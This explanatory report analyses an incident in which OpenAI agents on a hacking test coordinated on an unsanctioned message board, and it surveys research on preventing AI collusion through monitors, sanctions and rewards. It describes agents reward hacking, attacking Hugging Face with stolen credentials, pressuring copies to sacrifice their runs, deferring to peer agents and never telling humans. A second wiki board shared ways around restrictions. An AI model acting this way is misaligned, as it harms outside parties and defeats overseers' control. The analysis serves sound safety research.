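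OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to break into a practice program through one particular flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are unintentionally impossible. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed that they could leave messages where other agents would find them.

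The main board began on the evening of July 8th, when an agent asked for ideas after concluding that its task was impossible. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13th, about 1,200 agents had used the board and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly because they hoped to find information about how OpenAI would score the test. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

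### How the agents organised themselves

Of the messages that Wijk and colleagues could classify, excluding files, about 53% shared information or ideas and 27% were questions or requests. Agents offered to review each other's work, apologised for false alarms and formed teams with others that had the same task. The board's founder gave its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and much more computing time, so that the newcomer could continue the work.

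The newcomer became the board's most important coordinator. It assigned hundreds of jobs, about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Agents that accepted a job often passed parts of it on to others. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work from this coordinator, either directly or through other agents.

The agents also developed rules for sharing resources. An agent could declare itself the owner of something, ask others to hold off or veto a plan. In one case, an agent's file disappeared and the agent did not respond. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to replace the file, since only the owner was supposed to. It looked at how another agent had handled a similar situation, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

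These rules did not always work. One agent proposed a riskier step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and took their silence as consent. Another found that somebody had overwritten its work despite its request to hold off.

On July 13th, an agent reported that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an unwanted response. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically, which let readers check that a message came from the holder of a particular key. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and signed 429 messages. Signatures make it harder to impersonate another agent, but an agent could still escape a bad reputation by switching to a new key. The agents seem to have used signatures mainly to show that an order was genuine, and at least one agent acted on a signed order without checking the signature.

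### Volunteers and recruits

Some of the group's experiments could ruin the run of the agent that carried them out. The agent might crash, lose access to what it needed or have to finish early, and it usually wouldn't benefit. The Southampton programs of 2004 also gave up their scores for a teammate, but their programmers had written this into the code.

The main coordinator appointed recruiters, which looked for agents that were running out of budget. Many agents described themselves as "poisoned", meaning they thought they had already disqualified themselves, and recruiters told them they had nothing left to lose. One agent volunteered for a test that might permanently end its run and announced what it was about to do. It never reported back, and within minutes the others warned each other not to repeat the test.

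An agent called KAM1196A promised to run an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail its task, reasoning that "We should obey collective." It then tried to put the experiment off for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its commitment, arguing that its own run was already worthless and that the results would help hundreds of others. KAM1196A counted its unused budget as a reason to refuse, but concluded that "continuity and fairness says go" and then "We'll honor." Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that it ran the experiment.

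Another agent had a very large budget left when recruiters asked it to end its run early. It objected that this would throw away its own chance, and the others urged it to go ahead. It agreed after deciding that its chance was probably close to zero.

That belief may have been wrong because, as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI was not running the check that the "poisoned" agents feared. Some of these agents may have given up runs that could still have passed because of a mistake that was repeatedly posted on the board.

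### Agents that said no

Not every agent put the group first. An agent called 49903 proposed one of these risky experiments, and several others tried it. When its own turn came, it estimated that the experiment had more than a 10% chance of spoiling its result and would add little to what the group already knew. It cancelled the experiment minutes before the end.

Others refused for ethical reasons. One agent recognised that another was attacking Hugging Face, called this malicious and decided to stay away. A second found that it could restart or delete the company's machines but did neither because of the ethical risk, although it kept using stolen credentials. A third wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and first asked the board for its consent. Another agent, which had probably joined the attack itself, vetoed the idea as manipulation, and the email was never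 sent.

Such refusals were rare. Of 533 agents that were already using the board when the attack took off, over 90% joined in, some perhaps only briefly. Agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. One gave this reason for continuing: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

None of the agents told a human. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Some decided reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to do it and did not look for one. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, treating the other agents as the proper authority. This is probably the investigation's most discouraging finding for anyone hoping that agents will report each other.

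### What the prisoner's dilemma explains

Ordinary incentives explain much of the cooperation. In Anthropic's experiment with three agents on one server, the agents fought because only one of them could succeed. On the message board, one agent's success did not prevent another's, and a discovery about the test could help hundreds of agents. Posting a useful message took very little effort.

Larger contributions create a many-player version of the prisoner's dilemma, which economists call a *public goods game*. Suppose a piece of research takes 1 point of effort from the agent that does it and is worth 0.1 points to each of 50 agents, including that one. The group gains 4 points overall, but the agent that does the work loses 0.9. Each agent would do best to read the others' results without doing any research itself, which is called *free-riding*.

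Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding of this kind, although agents did prefer work that would help with their own tasks. Reciprocity seems to explain little of what happened. In a repeated game, the threat of losing future help could discourage free-riding, but here anyone who had found the board could read it, so the group had no easy way to shut out an agent that gave nothing back. Explicit trades, in which one agent offered a service on condition that the other did the same, made up only a tiny share of the messages.

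It explains even less about the volunteers. Suppose a pass is worth 10 points to an agent. By sacrificing its run, an agent with a 2% chance of passing gives up 0.2 points on average, while one with a 40% chance gives up 4, so recruiters have good reason to approach agents that expect to fail. But an agent that cares only about its own result would refuse in both cases, because its δ is zero: its run is about to end and nobody can return the favor.

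A small concern for others changes the answer. If the experiment would raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each, they would gain 300 points in total. The agent with little to lose should then volunteer if it values a point for another agent at more than 1/150 of a point for itself. The agent with a 40% chance should volunteer if it values that point at more than about 1/8. The recruiters' argument that one sacrifice would save hundreds therefore gave an agent with even slight goodwill towards the others a good reason to volunteer. The game cannot explain where that goodwill came from.

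KAM1196A's decision comes close to honour, defined earlier as keeping a promise when breaking it would bring a better result. It was in its last round, and nobody could have punished it after its run ended. But if it accepted that its run was already worthless, it gave up almost nothing by keeping the promise, and in its reasoning it mentioned the benefit to others as well as fairness. Its principal would also never have approved the promise.

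### Where might the goodwill have come from?

**Shared goals.** Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, allowing more than one motive per agent. Ninety-seven wanted information about the scoring and 89 wanted a solution to their task or records of other attempts, while only 21 mentioned helping peers, strengthening the group or returning favours. Most agents joined at least partly for their own benefit. Self-interest explains the size of the attack much better than loyalty does, but it cannot explain why an agent would give up its own run, unless the agent had come to see the group's success as its goal.

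Agents may side with each other because developers train models to respond to requests and follow instructions, and a message from another agent can look much like either. Of the same 100 agents, 25 were acting partly on an assignment from another agent or as part of a division of labour. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained these agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could have led them to treat the board's requests as legitimate. KAM1196A's remark about obeying the collective fits this explanation well. Researchers could test it by sending an agent the same request from a stranger, a fellow agent and its principal, and comparing how often it agrees.

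**Persuasion.** Both KAM1196A and the agent with the very large budget hesitated, then gave in under pressure. In most cases the recruiters were probably copies of the model they were trying to convince, and an argument that one copy finds compelling is likely to work on another. But persuasion depends on some existing willingness to help the group, and several agents took risks for the group without any recorded pressure, describing what they were doing as altruistic.

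**Imitation of human writing.** In fiction, characters often sacrifice themselves for their group, and the agents' messages used the same vocabulary. One coordinator told a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath", a video game term for permanent death. A model that starts writing such a scene may continue it the way these stories usually go. If so, agents should volunteer less often when the same choice is described in dry technical language.

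**Similarity between copies.** An agent that expects its copies to reason as it does might choose the rule it would like all of them to follow. Before any copy knows whether its own run will go wrong, they all stand to gain from a rule that those with ruined runs will help the rest. But an agent that already knows its run is ruined has nothing to gain from the others following the rule. To help them anyway, it has to stick to a policy it would have chosen before it knew, which is a step beyond the evidential reasoning described earlier. Wijk and colleagues quote no reasoning that includes this step.

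**Reward during training.** Training could produce roughly the pattern that Wijk and colleagues describe, in which agents are eager to join but willing to sacrifice themselves mainly when they think they have failed. OpenAI's agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. If training rewards each run for its own result, an agent that passes by using a tip from a board gets more reward, so the model learns to look for boards and trust them. Training should discourage agents from giving up a good chance of passing to help others, because doing so lowers their reward. But an agent that was going to fail anyway gets no reward whether it helps or not, so training would not discourage it from helping. This is a conjecture, because the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

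OpenAI's list of causes, as summarised by Luo and colleagues, includes reward hacking, unauthorised communication and agents adopting goals from one another. These are compatible with most of the explanations above. Shared goals and habits from training seem enough to explain why so many agents joined. The most plausible explanation for the sacrifices seems to be that training made agents ready to help and persuasive requests made them more so, but nobody has yet run the experiments that would distinguish this from imitation.

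### How reliable are the records?

The three investigators had unusually good access. They could read the agents' private reasoning as well as their messages, and they estimate that their transcripts cover a little over 90% of the relevant activity on the board. But the transcripts were often millions of tokens long, and the investigators had only six days at OpenAI. They used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, with about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI.

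GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models on the message board. Wijk and colleagues found that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent had behaved deceptively. They did not catch it lying, but they are not confident that they would have. The figures for motives deserve particular caution, because a reader that is too charitable could easily mistake self-interested or confused behaviour for altruism, and the researchers did not have time to check those figures in detail.

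The records had gaps. Agents had altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as tests. OpenAI allowed the report to quote only thirty passages of the agents' reasoning, so it paraphrases the rest. The investigators could not question the internal model that made up most of the group, so they could not test whether it would behave the same way again. OpenAI had also selected the transcripts, mainly by searching for agents that had come across the board. Tens of thousands of agents never found it, so they provide no evidence of how many would have refused to join.

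### A second message board

On 4 September 2026 the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety organisation, reported that it had found another group of agents communicating on the open internet. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (collusion.wiki, 2026) describes about 18,000 posts on a small German wiki run by volunteers. The agents, which identified themselves as OpenAI's, were working on tasks that required looking things up on the web. They used the wiki to save and share answers, to coordinate, and to pass on ways around their restrictions.

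According to Common Dreams' *'Things Are Getting Even More Insane'* (2026), which relays reporting by Reuters, the agents stopped posting on June 22nd, a day after OpenAI apparently intervened. The Nightingale researchers believe this group was separate from the one that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI denies that its agents were hacking the site and said it could not respond fully because it had not seen the report before publication.

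This second case makes it harder to blame the July incident entirely on impossible tasks or on a test that asked agents to break into software. These agents were doing the ordinary work of looking up facts, and they still pooled their answers when their developer apparently did not want them to. They also kept trying to communicate while the site's owner was deleting their pages, which suggests that they did not see someone else's objection as a reason to stop.

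However, the Nightingale researchers could see only what the agents posted. An agent that shares an answer may want to help others, expect help in return or just need somewhere to store its notes, and its wiki post would look the same in each case. The researchers also could not tell whether the agents were being trained or tested. If they were being trained, and the shared answers earned them rewards, OpenAI may have been unknowingly teaching its models to collude.

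## How can agents be made to cooperate without colluding?

The agents on the two message boards worked together in ways their principals would have welcomed on an authorised job. A designer therefore has to encourage cooperation in some situations and prevent it in others.

### Three ways a group can fail

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts group failures by the agents' objectives and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

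| Failure | The agents' goals | Do people want cooperation? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same | Yes | Two cars pull over to different sides and block an ambulance |
| Conflict | Different, with room for mutual gain | Yes | Two trading agents cheat each other and earn 1 point instead of 3 |
| Collusion | The same or different | No | Two shops keep their prices high |

The ambulance example comes from an experiment in the report. The researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to make way by moving right, as in the United States, and another to move left, as in India. Each rule was sound on its own, but the two were incompatible. Copies without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the trained copies failed in 31.

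A classification like this lists failures without explaining them. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) argues that a designer can't learn from a list of risks which rules of interaction are enough to produce collusion. Finding this out takes experiments that change one rule at a time.

### Why testing agents one at a time is not enough

Developers still test their models mostly alone. A group can fail even if every member passes, for at least three reasons.

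**Safe agents can form an unsafe group.** In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to a single agent and to a team of agents built on the same model. Ten of the twelve jobs were to write business proposals for situations where US federal agencies had taken action against real companies. The other two were to write software, such as a news recommender for a site where false stories attract more readers.

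The teams met the business goals better but followed Claude's published behaviour guidelines less closely. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams for ethics on a scale from 1 to 7. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal got a perfect ethics score, but the gap was still 2.27 points when refusals were excluded. Language models did the scoring, but people who rated 74 of the proposals found the same gap.

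Because the work was divided, each agent thought about a narrow piece of it and lost sight of the ethical limits on the whole. A refusal would count as a success in a test of a single agent, but it did not stop the team. When some agents refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and carried on. Adding reviewers was not enough to solve these problems.

People can also exploit the division of labour on purpose. Will Anderson, the Foundation's research strategist, describes a real case in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026). A hacking group had Claude break a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks, then gave the tasks to other Claude agents, which carried them out.

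Anderson sees the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as a sign that when one copy of a model misbehaves, other copies are likely to misbehave too. He adds that most agents probably found the message board because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much the other agents influenced them.

**Small tendencies add up.** Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles. After each rewrite, they tested whether the text still supported correct answers to ten factual questions. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Each rewrite lost roughly 6% of the remaining correct answers, which researchers might dismiss as minor if they tested only one. Rare behaviour also becomes more likely to appear as the number of agents grows. If each of 100 agents independently has a 1% chance of proposing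 a forbidden plan, there is a 63% chance that at least one will propose it, and the others can then join in.

### The same tools serve both kinds of cooperation

Memory lets an agent reward a reliable partner, but it also lets a shop punish a rival for cutting prices. Communication, stable identities and binding commitments can likewise support either cooperation or collusion.

Suppose a platform lets agents report on each other, and each trading agent meets a new partner every day. As shown earlier, an agent does at least as well by being honest as by cheating if q, the chance that news of a breach spreads, is at least (1 − δ) / δ.

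Now suppose shop agents use the same platform, and each sells next to a different rival every day. With the profits given earlier, a shop that undercuts its rival earns 15 today instead of 10. If other shops hear about it and respond with low prices from then on, it earns 5 instead of 10 in every later round. Keeping the price high therefore pays if

q × 5δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 5, which again simplifies to q ≥ (1 − δ) / δ.

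At δ = 0.8, spreading the news of one breach in four is just enough to sustain both honest trade and the cartel. Faster or more accurate reports strengthen both.

A failed delivery harms the partner, while a price cut helps the customer. The platform could therefore let only customers rate shops, since customers have no reason to complain about low prices. But the shops could still exchange reports elsewhere.

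Cutting communication to prevent plotting can also make honest agents easier to fool. In further tests by Nakamura and colleagues, several agents repeatedly spread a false claim about another agent, such as that it was away all week. The other agents often resisted the claim when they could check it with each other through short routes in the network.

### Make it pay to follow the rules

The simplest measure is to stop rewarding agents for breaking rules. In September 2026, agents approved each other's unchecked work. Only enormous fines would have deterred them, but their principal could have given them the third option of reporting that the log was incomplete.

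A correct verdict earned 10 points, so accepting unchecked work earned 8.7 on average when the work was 87% accurate. If reporting a missing log earned 9 points, an agent without the log would do best to report it. An agent with the complete log would still do best to check the work, provided that checking was accurate and took little effort. The reward for reporting has to fall between the average scores for accepting unchecked work and for checking it properly. At 95% accuracy, that range is only 9.5 to 10 points, so the reward becomes harder to set correctly as the agents improve.

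Changing agents' payoffs can also fail to have the intended effect, as an experiment in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows. The paper covers 15 risks that arise in groups of agents. In the experiment, agents A, B and C each needed a shared computer for a 6-hour stage and then a 4-hour stage, but only 20 cheap hours were available. An agent that finished a stage could move one other agent to the front of the queue.

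When this was free, A and C tended to promote each other, used all 20 hours and finished their jobs, while B could not. With a fee of $80, the alliance usually broke up once A had finished, and the researchers counted fewer cases of monopolisation. But under the rules of the game, B was no better off, because A and C had used 16 hours, the remaining 4 were too few for B's first stage, and B could not afford the expensive hours. C now failed to finish as well.

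Huang and colleagues found that warnings against collusion or unfairness often failed to stop either one when it still raised agents' payoffs and nothing in the environment prevented it. The main objection to relying on payoffs is that the designer has to foresee which behaviour they will reward. In an open market, no single designer sets the payoffs.

### Train agents to care about others

A *prosocial reward* gives an agent credit for other agents' points as well as its own. Suppose training rewards A with its own points plus w times B's. If B delivers, delivering is worth 3 + 3w to A and cheating is worth 5, so A should deliver when w is at least 2/3. If B cheats, delivering is worth 5w and cheating is worth 1 + w, so A should deliver when w is at least 1/4. When w is above 2/3, A should therefore deliver no matter what B does, even in a single round.

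This has two drawbacks. An agent with such a high w keeps delivering to a partner that always cheats, so its principal earns nothing. Giving weight to the wrong party also produces collusion. With the shops' profits, a w of 5/8 on the rival's earnings is enough to make pricing high the best choice whatever the rival does, without threats or repetition. To prevent this, the reward has to include the customers. In Calvano and colleagues' market, buyers lost about $1.70 for every extra dollar the firms earned. At that rate, if two shops together earn 10 more, their customers lose 17. If A gives both its rival and the customers a weight of 2/3, high prices at both shops lower its reward by 3 compared with low prices.

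A *moral reward* penalises an act whatever its result. Training could deduct 3 points each time an agent cheats a partner that delivered in the last round, so that cheating earns 2 points instead of 5. The same rule would penalise a shop for undercutting a rival that kept its price high, and so discourage price competition. Moral training therefore has to teach an agent what kinds of loyalty are acceptable, which is much harder than teaching it to be loyal.

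Hammond and colleagues cite experiments in which reinforcement learners cooperated more in social dilemmas when their rewards penalized unequal results or waste. The learners were game-playing programs in simple worlds. Hammond and colleagues also warn that it may not always be possible to adjust other agents' objectives, and suggest instead removing harmful tendencies, such as vengefulness, from training data or training methods.

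Evidence from language models mostly shows how training can go wrong. Training agents to resist exploitation may make them ruthless. According to Anderson, Claude began to lie and form cartels in Vending-Bench Arena after Anthropic introduced business training and training to resist hostile agents. When Anthropic removed this training for Claude Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared, although cartels returned with Opus 5. Training for teamwork may also lead agents to obey agents they shouldn't. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent was an important reason they deferred to other agents in July.

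### Use different models

Using different models should make failures less likely to coincide. Suppose three monitors each miss 10% of rule-breaking. All three will miss the same case 0.1% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 10% of the time if they are copies that always make the same mistakes. Anderson therefore recommends that monitors come from a different family of models than the agents they watch.

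Experiments by Lee and by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues showed that diversity is a less reliable defence against collusion between firms. In the second study, *Institutional AI*, pairs of different models averaged 3.2 on a collusion scale from 0 to 4, compared with 3.0 for pairs of the same model. One reason may be that models from different companies learn from much the same text. They also face the same incentives in a market, where even dissimilar firms can see that high prices are profitable.

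Mixing can also make agents fail to coordinate, as the ambulance experiment shows. It therefore seems most useful between an agent and its monitor, where disagreement is valuable, and least useful in a team whose members must act quickly without talking.

### Verifiable identities and enforceable contracts

One remedy for agents that escape a bad reputation by restarting under a new name is to distrust newcomers. Suppose everyone refuses to cooperate with a new identity for its first k rounds, so that it earns 1 point a round instead of 3. Cheating and starting again then gains 2 points today and loses 2 in each of the next k rounds, so honesty pays if

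δ + δ² + … + δᵏ ≥ 1.

Two rounds of distrust are enough to deter cheating at δ = 0.8, and three at δ = 0.6. But honest newcomers face the same distrust, which protects established firms from competition.

A verified identity, linked to the agent's principal, avoids this problem because a restarted agent keeps its record. Hammond and colleagues suggest permanent agent identifiers and logs that reveal tampering, which would also help investigators reconstruct incidents. They warn that such monitoring could invade the principals' privacy. Identity alone also doesn't make cooperation honest. The agents in July signed their messages partly to show that the group's orders were genuine.

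Contracts can make cooperation possible even between strangers who meet only once. One form uses a *mediator*, a program that each player can allow to move on its behalf. The mediator cooperates if both players use it and defects for a player that uses it alone. If B uses the mediator, A earns 3 points by using it too and at most 1 otherwise. If B doesn't use it, A earns at least as much with the mediator as without. Neither player can therefore do worse by using the mediator, whatever the other does.

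*CoopEval* (2026) is, as far as its researchers know, the first study to give language-model agents a mediator. It compares four families of mechanisms, including mediation and reputation, in four social dilemmas with six models. The comparison should show whether agents use a mechanism that, in theory, they should use.

Two shops could use the same mediator to fix prices. Human courts limit this danger by enforcing delivery contracts but not cartel agreements. A program that carries out contracts automatically would enforce both unless somebody designed it not to. Hammond and colleagues add that agents could use binding commitments to make threats. A register that customers and regulators can inspect would help, because any contract that harms them would have to appear where they could object to it. Agents could still make private deals, but the register wouldn't enforce them, so the agents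 would have to rely on the weaker incentives of the repeated game.

### Rules with outside sanctions

An authority that doesn't control the agents can still punish what they do. *Institutional AI* tested this in the market that Lin and colleagues had studied, where two firms can each specialise in one good instead of competing in both. The firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three pairs of the same model and three mixed pairs. The researchers compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each:

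1. The firms had no rules against collusion.
2. Each firm's prompt contained a written ban on collusion and on dividing the market, which nobody enforced.
3. A program watched the firms' public output and punished signs of collusion. A firm first got a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and could finally face suspension from the market. Firms that returned to competition could reduce their fines.

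The monitoring program used fixed thresholds and no language model. It looked for firms that changed their output together, kept it unusually similar, specialised heavily or dominated one good. The researchers then graded each run from 0 (no collusion) to 4 (severe) by how far specialisation and market concentration exceeded their competitive levels.

| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
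|---|---|---|---|
| Average level of collusion | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban had almost no effect on average. It seemed to reduce collusion with Grok (from 3.20 to 2.40) and increase it with GPT-5 Mini (from 2.93 to 3.60), though with only 15 runs per cell, some of this may be chance. Enforcement reduced collusion for all six pairs.

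The researchers explain this with a simple condition. Sanctions deter collusion if

p × S ≥ the extra profit from colluding,

where p is the chance of punishment and S is its cost. In Lin and colleagues' market, dividing the goods raised a firm's profit by about 356 a round, to 1,800. A fine of 35% takes 630 of this profit, so it deters only if the chance of a fine is at least 57% each round. A fine of 100% needs a chance of only 20%. A written ban without enforcement has a p of zero.

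Over the 90 governed runs, however, the program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, almost five fines per run, and it took action in all but nine runs. Sanctions seem to have worked partly by correcting the firms repeatedly, not only by teaching them to obey, so an authority has to keep monitoring them.

The results may also overstate how much customers would gain. The program punished specialisation and concentration, and the researchers used the same two measures to grade the runs. A firm could therefore improve its grade by making some of both goods while restricting its total output. Lower profits suggest that competition did increase, but the fines may account for part of the fall. The researchers acknowledge that firms could learn to game fixed thresholds, and they have not yet tested markets with more than two firms or with communication between them.

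The experiment also doesn't prove that written rules are useless, since Claude Opus 5.5 refused to collude in games where the management never intervened. A model can obey a prohibition without sanctions if training has made it take the prohibition seriously, but a customer can't easily tell which models will. Rules enforced from outside don't depend on the model's character, but they require somebody with authority over the whole market who can see what the agents do and penalize their principals.

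### Will better models solve the problem?

One reason for optimism is that Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as models get better at communicating and predicting each other. Anthropic's experiments with conflicting orders and shared facts are consistent with this, since its strongest models did best at reaching truces and pooling what they knew. A more capable agent should also recognize more often that a fight will leave everyone worse off.

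The same report warns that conflict and collusion may get worse as agents become more capable, because the agents' goals are at odds with what people want. An agent that is better at predicting its rivals is also better at keeping a cartel together. Anderson argues that groups that form against their principals' wishes will tend to have ambitious goals. He reasons that agents look for help when they are stuck, and that as models improve, the ones that still get stuck will be those attempting the most ambitious tasks. He admits that the July incident gives this mixed support, because that group never sought much more than the answers to its test.

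Few experiments directly test the pessimists' claim. Huang and colleagues suggest that collusion will increase as agents become more capable and more like people. The three sellers in their market colluded in one of five runs with a basic prompt, in none when the prompt advised them to value long-term returns, and in three when it also gave them a patient, reward-seeking personality. These differences came from the wording of the prompts, so they are little evidence about capability, and there were only five runs per prompt. Shen and colleagues give stronger evidence that a group can be more effective at the wrong goal, but they compared teams with single agents built on the same model. Their comparison shows the effect of organising agents into a team, and a better model might narrow or widen the gap between teams and single agents.

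The two sides are partly talking about different failures. Greater skill should help agents that share a goal their principals approve of. When cooperation harms someone outside the group, skill alone gives an agent no reason to stop, so the outcome depends on its training and on what it stands to lose. The change from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 suggests that a developer can make a model both more capable and less collusive, but it doesn't show that this will happen when the developer isn't trying.
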